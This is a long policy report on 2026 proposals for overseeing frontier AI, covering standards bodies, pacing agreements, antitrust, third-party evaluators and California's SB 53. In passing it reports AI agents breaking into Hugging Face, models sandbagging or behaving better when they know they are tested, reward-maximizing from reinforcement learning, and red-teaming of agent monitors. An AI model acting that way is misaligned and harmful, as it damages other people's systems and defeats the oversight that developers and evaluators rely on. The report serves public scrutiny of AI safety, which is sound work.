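In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led body to test frontier models, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that FINRA oversees American stockbrokers, with funding from the industry and supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission.

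Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The body would test the models for deception and for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and formal rules could follow quickly once the tests had proved effective. Its board would include independent experts and open-source community members, and it would devise the benchmarks for deciding which models count as "frontier", as Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reported. If the tests found a major risk, the body could also coordinate a slowdown, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

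FINRA's power comes from the law. Brokers who deal with the American public generally have to join it, and it can fine them or bar them from the business. Until Hassabis's body had similar powers, a developer could skip the tests whenever a rival was about to launch. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a release, while Altman wanted a US-led international forum like the one that inspects nuclear sites.

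FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk offending one of them. A body for frontier AI would depend on fees from perhaps half a dozen companies. Mark, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a similar body whose board would include every member company and independent directors approved by a government agency. Mark accepts that companies might gain control of it, but argues that they already influence AI policy through private lobbying and that a formal process would at least be public. This is a reasonable point, but the body would also let companies help write their own tests, which lobbying usually does not.

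Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body in mid-September, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing can't change how companies behave unless someone also makes them fix the problems testers find.

### Amodei's plan for slowing down together

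That same month, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan has three steps. The first is to have evaluators work inside each company. This needs no agreement between rivals, but it would help them check whether everyone was keeping one. In the second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on how fast AI advances. The third would extend the limits to China and other authoritarian states. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, the limits could apply to computing power, the design of training runs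 or the use of AI to improve AI. Developers could also agree on checkpoints, so that a model able to break into a certain share of software would have to pass set tests before anyone developed it further.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to show the behavior that safety researchers needed to study. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. As in Gan's model, the benefit depends on how much safety researchers can learn in that time.

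Anthropic also suggested ways to measure the pace. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August and had contributed to more than 90% of it. Anthropic's monitoring systems blocked about one in 47,000 decisions by its agents. In one week in July, 6% of the computing power for research and development went to safety work, close to the 5% that Gan uses as a starting point. Developers could agree on limits for numbers like these, but someone has to decide when Claude "led" a piece of work and what counts as safety. OpenAI and its critics still disagree about what counts as safety under the company's 20% promise.

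By November, Amodei was asking for a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators inside each company. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes him as saying that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

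### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which makes many of the chips that train frontier models. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

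Each company committed to four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine describes:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, especially where it could help with computer attacks or with biological or chemical weapons. They also have to keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
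3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The accord has no penalties or deadlines and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, so Gan doesn't expect it to slow the race. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

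The newsletter AI Central argues that every signatory already had all four layers and that the accord falls short of what several of them had publicly demanded that month. The first claim is hard to test because the accord doesn't define how good a control has to be. A company could say it has the second layer whether two people or two hundred check its safeguards.

The accord may still matter because a company that falsely tells customers or investors that an outside auditor has checked its controls risks breaking consumer-protection or securities law. It may also matter because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and acknowledged, in text quoted by IANS, that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Altman relied on the promise to set standards when he backed a common limit two months later, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s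 chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

### OpenAI's limit and Anthropic's reply

On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is that developers should limit how much smarter than people AI may become, and raise the limit as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that before a model passes each agreed threshold, its developer should show that it has good enough safeguards. For the first threshold, this would mainly mean showing that people can still monitor what the model is doing. They wrote that OpenAI had paused some training in September without knowing whether other developers held themselves to similar standards, and that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

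They suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the main yardstick. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave the two tokens that actually came next probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean of those probabilities is √(1/2 × 1/8) = 1/4. Perplexity is one divided by this mean, or 4, the same as for a choice between four equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss, instead.

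OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made a similar proposal on November 22, but it didn't specify what developers would have to achieve before they passed the limit, how anyone would measure it or who would check, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*. The later statement also left enforcement open. OpenAI published its own perplexity figures, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from its internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

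Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4. He welcomed the figures but argued that a limit based on them would miss much of what makes a model capable. Perplexity measures only pretraining, the first stage, while reinforcement learning can later make a model far more capable without changing it. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on a combined index of benchmarks, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the results:

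| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Score on the capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they could have released o3, the most capable of the four, but not GPT-4.5. Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily game the measure and that a limit on pretraining would push them toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what its developers want.

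thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that developers also split text into tokens differently and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Pachocki accepts both this and the problem with later training, and OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests. Kaplan concedes that better pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. This gives OpenAI some reason to look at pretraining, since its first threshold is about monitoring.

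Kaplan prefers a combination of benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up research, evaluators inside companies, and a wait before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. These would probably track the danger better than perplexity does. But several of them depend on judgment, and a company that wants to release a model can dispute a judgment more easily than a number. The waiting period is an exception because anyone with access to the company's records can count the days.

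### What US law lets competitors agree on

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", which means a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the agreement harmed the market. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

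An agreement between competitors to slow down looks a lot like a restriction on output. Regulators have good reason to be suspicious, because an agreement to hold back a technology can harm the public as easily as protect it. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of having agreed for years to delay equipment that would reduce smog. The carmakers settled without admitting that they had.

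Good motives are a weak defense for an agreement between competitors. In the 1970s, the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap work would produce unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that competitors can't justify such a ban by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. The main argument for pacing AI development is close to that claim, so developers could have trouble defending an agreement even under the rule of reason.

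Much depends on what exactly the companies agree to. Holland & Knight expect a court to look very differently at a joint promise to slow down and at joint safety research after which each company sets its own schedule. The likely treatment of five possible agreements is roughly this:

| What the developers agree to do | How a US court would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| Tell one another about accidents and safety methods | Weigh it under the rule of reason, and probably allow it if they share no prices or product plans |
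| Use the same safety tests, with each deciding what to do about the results | Weigh it, and probably allow it |
| Release no model that fails an agreed test | Uncertain, because it sets a standard but can also limit output |
| Limit the speed or size of everyone's training | Possibly condemn it as illegal in itself |
| Ask Congress together for a speed limit | Allow it, because competitors have a right to petition the government |

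The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research by guaranteeing that courts will use the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. But Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that the Act excludes agreements to restrict output. He suggests that Congress could allow such agreements where they demonstrably reduce a risk, for a limited time and under public review. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a specific plan. The government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024.

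Fear of antitrust lawsuits may already deter useful cooperation between AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead suspects antitrust worries were part of the reason.

That fear became more reasonable on September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported a slowdown, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

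The subscribers have to show that the companies made an agreement. Under a 2007 Supreme Court decision, it isn't enough that competitors acted alike. The companies could say that Amodei would hardly have asked permission to discuss limits if they had already agreed on them. The subscribers can reply that three of the companies were holding private talks that month, although the reported talks were about testing, not speed. The subscribers also have to show that they lost something, which is difficult because the companies kept releasing better models.

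According to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026), Amodei wants an antitrust waiver so that developers can discuss joint limits. ABC News reported that Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the waiver request "a ruse" and want safety talks to be structured differently.

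Altman is right that most safety work doesn't need an antitrust exemption, since companies can share accident reports and tests without one if they are careful. But they would probably need an exemption to agree among themselves to limit how fast they develop AI, as Amodei says. The president couldn't fully protect such an agreement, because a government promise not to prosecute wouldn't stop subscribers from suing. Congress could grant an exemption, but if it is willing to legislate, it could also set the limit itself, and the companies wouldn't have to meet in private to agree on one.

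### Whether safety rules would protect the leaders

Critics suspect that the leading developers want safety rules because the rules would hurt cheaper rivals. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that new companies could not afford to comply. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has also described the developers' safety campaign as a strategy to lock out competitors, according to AI Central.

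The economics behind this charge are sound. Audits and reports costing $50 million a year would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, but 10% of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $500 million a year. A limit on the pace of development would also help the leaders, because they could spend less on competing while their products took longer to become outdated. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down.

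Much of the competition comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying a subscription. In September, Mozilla estimated that these models were just over four months behind the best closed American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told the site that the timing of the calls for pacing was "very suspicious". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned against letting companies form "a safety cartel".

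Both also think the companies' worries about safety are genuine. Amodei told the US Senate in 2023 that AI needed testing and auditing, long before the competition of 2026, so cheap rivals can't be the only reason he wants rules. Axios found that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted to regulate only the few models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, which would spare most start-ups.

Unlike closed models, open-weight models can't be withdrawn after release, and users can remove the training that makes them refuse dangerous requests. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that she thinks the harm from this outweighs the benefit to security researchers. A rule that required safeguards to keep working after release could therefore ban powerful open-weight models without mentioning them. Whether that would be fair depends on how dangerous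 those models are, and their competitors shouldn't be the ones to decide.

Companies can use a standards body to keep out a rival's product. In 1980, a private American association that writes fire-safety codes was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Steel producers said that burning plastic would give off toxic fumes, and the danger may have been real. But they also recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which failed by 394 votes to 390. A plastics manufacturer sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld the ruling in its favor. Developers of open-weight models could bring a similar case if their rivals took over an AI standards body. They would be less likely to need to if independent directors held a majority on its board and small developers paid little or nothing for tests.

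### Two industries that policed themselves

In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Four years later, the US chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accidents and other dangers that every member had to adopt.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the program reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions that plants must report to the US government, weighted each chemical by toxicity, and compared plants of similar size in the same line of business between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to take part. Members did not clean up faster than other companies, and there was some evidence that they cleaned up more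 slowly.

Members reported on their own progress, and by the time of the study the association had not expelled any company for failing to follow the codes. A company could therefore benefit from the program's reputation and leave the expense of following the codes to others. Expulsion would not have been a severe penalty anyway, because companies could sell chemicals without being members.

The program seems to have worked better against accidents. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that it reduced accidents at members' plants by 69%. A company has its own reasons to follow a code against explosions, which stop production and kill its workers, whereas neighbors bear most of the harm from slow pollution. If AI is similar, voluntary standards should do more to prevent failures that embarrass the developer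 or lose it money than to prevent harm to strangers.

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, within months of the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that March. Its inspectors, many of them on loan from other operators, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how the institute shows the grades to the assembled chief executives, which embarrasses those with badly run plants in front of their peers. The grades also affect what operators pay for insurance.

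Even so, the institute needed a regulator's backing. It had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. Directors could ignore a bad grade more easily while the plant was earning money. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after finding that control-room staff slept on duty. The institute then sent the owner's directors a scathing report, and the company's two top executives soon left.

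In 1980, a typical American reactor shut down unexpectedly about seven times. By the late 1990s, it did so less than once a year. Nobody knows how much of this improvement the institute caused, because the government also tightened its rules and operators gained experience. Both the institute and the government failed to notice acid damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that the acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

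The institute's sanctions were credible because operators couldn't run a reactor without insurance and a license, and outsiders inspected them whether or not they admitted to a problem. Operators had little reason to hide things from one another, since most sold electricity at regulated prices in territories where they had no competitors. An accident at one plant could also turn the public against all of them.

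AI developers share that last concern, but they compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. As it stands, the White House Accord resembles Responsible Care, except that it requires an outside auditor from the start. Insurers may not be able to discipline developers, since Anthropic doubts that it can insure itself against a catastrophe. Suppliers of chips and computing power could do more damage by cutting off a developer that breaks the rules. But they would lose a great deal of revenue, some compete with their own customers, and a joint refusal to supply could violate antitrust law. A government that could stop a release would apply pressure more simply.

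### How Chinese developers limit an American agreement

No Chinese company signed the accord, and many of the best open-weight models come from China. Unless American developers are willing to fall behind, their agreement can't give safety researchers more extra time than the length of the American lead. Suppose American developers are four months ahead and agree to work at half speed, while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The Chinese developers catch up after eight months, during which the Americans make four months' worth of progress, so safety researchers gain four months. If the Americans slow only to three-quarters speed, the Chinese developers take 16 months to catch up, but the gain is still four months.

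A four-month lead is far shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. But the lead may be longer than Mozilla's estimate implies, because American companies have unreleased models. Chinese developers might also slow down when the Americans do, since following a leader is easier than finding the way alone. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China is too far behind for pacing to threaten the West's lead. Amodei wants to lengthen the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, and OpenAI reportedly supports this too.

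The alternative is to include Chinese developers. Musk suggested that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies test one another's models before release, according to Rubio-Licht. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reported that OpenAI called in September for international standards covering both open and closed models. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has set up a team to study the risks of more capable AI, so at least some Chinese developers take these risks seriously. The United States and China have also taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

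A hotline is much easier to agree on than a limit on the pace of AI development. Trump rejected a slowdown because he sees AI as a contest with China that only one side can win. In a passage that Alberto quotes, the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Chip restrictions, one of those barriers, could give American developers more time to slow down safely, but they also give China less reason to believe that an agreement on pacing is about safety.

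## Outside auditors and who pays them

Any agreement to slow down, whether between American rivals or with China, needs someone to check that developers keep it. Developers already let outsiders examine some of their models, and in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give them much more access. But evaluators depend on the company they examine for access, and some also depend on it for money.

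### What evaluators get and what they can publish

An evaluator typically receives a model before its release and tries to get it to do something dangerous, such as break into a computer or help plan work with a virus. The version they get matters because a model that refuses to help with a weapon may still contain the information needed to make one. In 2024, Google DeepMind gave outsiders only versions of Gemini with safety training and didn't let them retrain the models, according to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes deeper access to GPT-5. Some testers got versions without safeguards, and others could read the model's written reasoning, which can show that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

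Evaluators can also check a developer's argument. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible to see what a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat this test, so OpenAI asked several groups to criticize its method and changed the method in response.

The nonprofit METR does both kinds of work. In 2026 it tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release, according to its publications list. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at OpenAI found more.

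METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with too few people and questions that were too coarse. This criticism of the argument doesn't mean that METR found the model dangerous. METR (2026) published the review on May 8 and expected Anthropic to revise the report. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos, a more capable model that the review didn't cover.

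An evaluator may publish only what its contract allows. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI released in 2025, anything an evaluator learns by using an unreleased model is confidential, and OpenAI must approve publications in writing. OpenAI says it checks them for accuracy and confidential information. METR got better terms for a May 2026 report on the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no other editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

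*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw, which attackers could use as soon as they read about it. There is much less reason to delay publishing a finding that the company skipped a test.

Usually only the company can act on what an evaluator finds. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that an evaluator's work may achieve little if it has little influence on a developer's decisions. Miranda Bogen told Rubio-Licht that evaluators also need a way to alert people outside the company when a model fails.

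### What "employee-like access" has meant so far

Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR researchers had received the promised laptops and offices, along with roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the models are built. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can require METR to redact information in a few predefined categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

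Only METR has this much access. Middle-tier evaluators see less but can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those on the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with four pilot projects, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary a good deal, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026):

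| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can interview |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
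| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for the use of OpenAI's own researchers |

The evaluators can see much less than an employee can. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can talk in depth. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

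thezvi's most serious criticism is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators largely for that purpose. Apollo may find out whether a model is deceptive, but nobody has the job of finding out whether a manager cut a test short because a rival was about to launch.

Employees may also be wary of talking to evaluators. That fall, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, as CNBC reported in *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less.

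Evaluators can also have more material than they can handle. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days at OpenAI and left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Giving outsiders access also gives attackers more targets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

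### How a customer can influence its auditor

Suppose Alder, one of the two invented developers from the earlier examples, pays an evaluator $2 million a year. The evaluator has a 90% chance of another contract after a friendly report and a 50% chance after a harsh one. If the honest report is harsh, writing it costs the evaluator an expected $800,000, even if nobody at Alder asks for a better result.

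OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the result. This rule prevents Alder from paying extra for a good report, but not from hiring a different evaluator next year. *Audit Cards* (2025) notes that companies in many fields have strong incentives to game audits and influence how auditors report them.

The problem is worse when an auditor does other business with the developer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays directly and already ran a joint business group with. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Goodfire is a less clear case. thezvi cites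 a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire could still sell itself to OpenAI, so it has a reason to stay on good terms.

Donations remove some of this pressure. Donors committed about $71 million to METR in six months of 2026. But METR still needs developers to give it access, and a developer that disliked its findings could offer the next assessment to another evaluator. Donors may also have their own interests. Anthropic's founders have pledged most of their shares to charity, and if some of those shares funded evaluators, the evaluators' budgets would depend on Anthropic's share price.

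### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that pollute heavily must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The regulator certified the auditors, limited them to three consecutive years at a factory and could ban those that cheated. Even so, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that factories could often buy an audit for less than it cost to take the measurements, and some auditors evidently didn't take them.

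The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system on all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly selected 233 for the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per factory, or about $900. Factories under the old system paid an average of 24,000.
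- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat readings most closely earned 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The researchers also had the engineers check some factories under the old system. At those factories, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points, or 80%, less likely to report falsely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

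About six months after the last audit, an independent survey found that factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest factories reduced their pollution the most, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for them.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and her colleagues think the parts depend on one another. If Alder can choose its auditor, for example, auditors still profit from a reputation for leniency, even when somebody checks their work.

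They also caution that the results may not apply elsewhere, but they cite a study of American credit ratings that found similar results. It compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

### Which parts would work for AI

A central fund would be easy to copy, but random assignment would be harder because only a few groups can examine a frontier model, and they have different skills. For example, Goodfire studies the inside of models, and SecureBio knows about biological threats. An independent body could still match evaluators to developers without giving the developers a choice, and rotate the evaluators as more groups qualify.

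The repeat visits are the hardest part to copy. Two engineers who measure the same chimney with the same instrument should get similar numbers, but a model's score also depends on the "harness", OpenAI's term for the tools and instructions that testers put around it. The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a test system on each attempt. An evaluator who allows one attempt will find that it succeeds 10% of the time, while one who allows ten independent attempts will find that it gets in at least once 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Both evaluators are honest, and regulators have no agreed standard for deciding which figure should worry them.

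If evaluators earned a bonus for matching each other, as in Gujarat, they might all choose the same easy test. An evaluator who found a danger that everyone else had missed would lose the bonus. It would be better to have a second team repeat the first team's test from its written instructions, and separately pay someone to look for what the test missed. This depends on evaluators describing their methods precisely. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that they do so.

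Gujarat's factories knew when their auditor was coming and could run their filters that day. Models can also behave better during a test. Apollo and OpenAI have found that a model's awareness of being tested affects how it behaves, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Evaluators therefore need records of what models do in ordinary internal use, which a short test before release can't provide.

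Some questions about developers, however, have definite answers. An evaluator can check whether the company released the same model that was tested and whether staff finished the safeguards they had promised. A second evaluator could repeat these checks, much as the engineers repeated the pollution readings. OpenAI's four projects leave out these checks, which cover many of the disputes over whether companies have kept their promises.

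Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity. No regulator has comparable power to act on AI evaluators' findings unless a law grants it.

### Four ways to appoint and pay evaluators

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company contracts | The developer | The developer or donors | The developer can drop a critic |
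| Industry levy | An independent body | All developers, through a fund | Developers may gain control of the body |
| Government licensing | The developer, from an approved list | Usually the developer | A lenient evaluator still wins more work |
| Government testing | The government | Taxpayers | Political pressure and limited staff |

Contracts between AI developers and outside auditors are quick to arrange, and without them there would have been almost no outside testing so far. They suit work meant to help the developer, such as Goodfire's, but they are a poor basis for telling the public whether the developer can be trusted.

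A levy would cost the companies little. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, a levy of 0.1% on its revenue would raise about $68 million a year, nearly as much as donors committed to METR in those six months. The standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed could collect the money and assign evaluators, if the companies paying the levy didn't control the body's board.

Licensing alone protects less than it seems to, since Gujarat's auditors were already licensed before the reform. The United States also relied on licensing after its accounting scandals. In 2002, Congress created a body that decides who may audit listed companies and can investigate and fine those auditors, but it let companies keep choosing their own auditors. Congress did not require companies to change auditors regularly, though three former heads of the securities regulator had asked it to.

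Government testers don't depend on developers for income, and they can use classified information about weapons that most private evaluators can't access. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release, as SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* reported. Britain's institute grew out of a task force with an initial budget of £100 million, while the American one received $10 million in 2024.

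A new government can change its testing institute's purpose. In June 2025, the Trump administration removed "safety" from the American institute's name and also gave it the job of guarding US companies against burdensome foreign rules. An institute with that job may hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses an American developer. It could still check private evaluators the way the engineering colleges checked auditors in Gujarat, by repeating a random sample of their tests and reporting any results it can't reproduce.

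## What governments and courts can require

Gujarat's auditors were backed by a regulator that could close a factory. Governments can similarly back an AI developer's safety commitments with rules that apply before anyone is hurt, and courts can make a developer pay for harm afterwards. By late 2026, California and the European Union both had safety rules for frontier developers in force, and California was suing OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

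### What the first laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company of that size has to:

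- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- publish a report with each new model that summarizes the company's assessment of catastrophic risk and says how far outside evaluators were involved;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any risk assessments of models it uses internally;
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

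A developer also may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework, though it has a defense if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, only the state's attorney general can sue. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its third-quarter pace.

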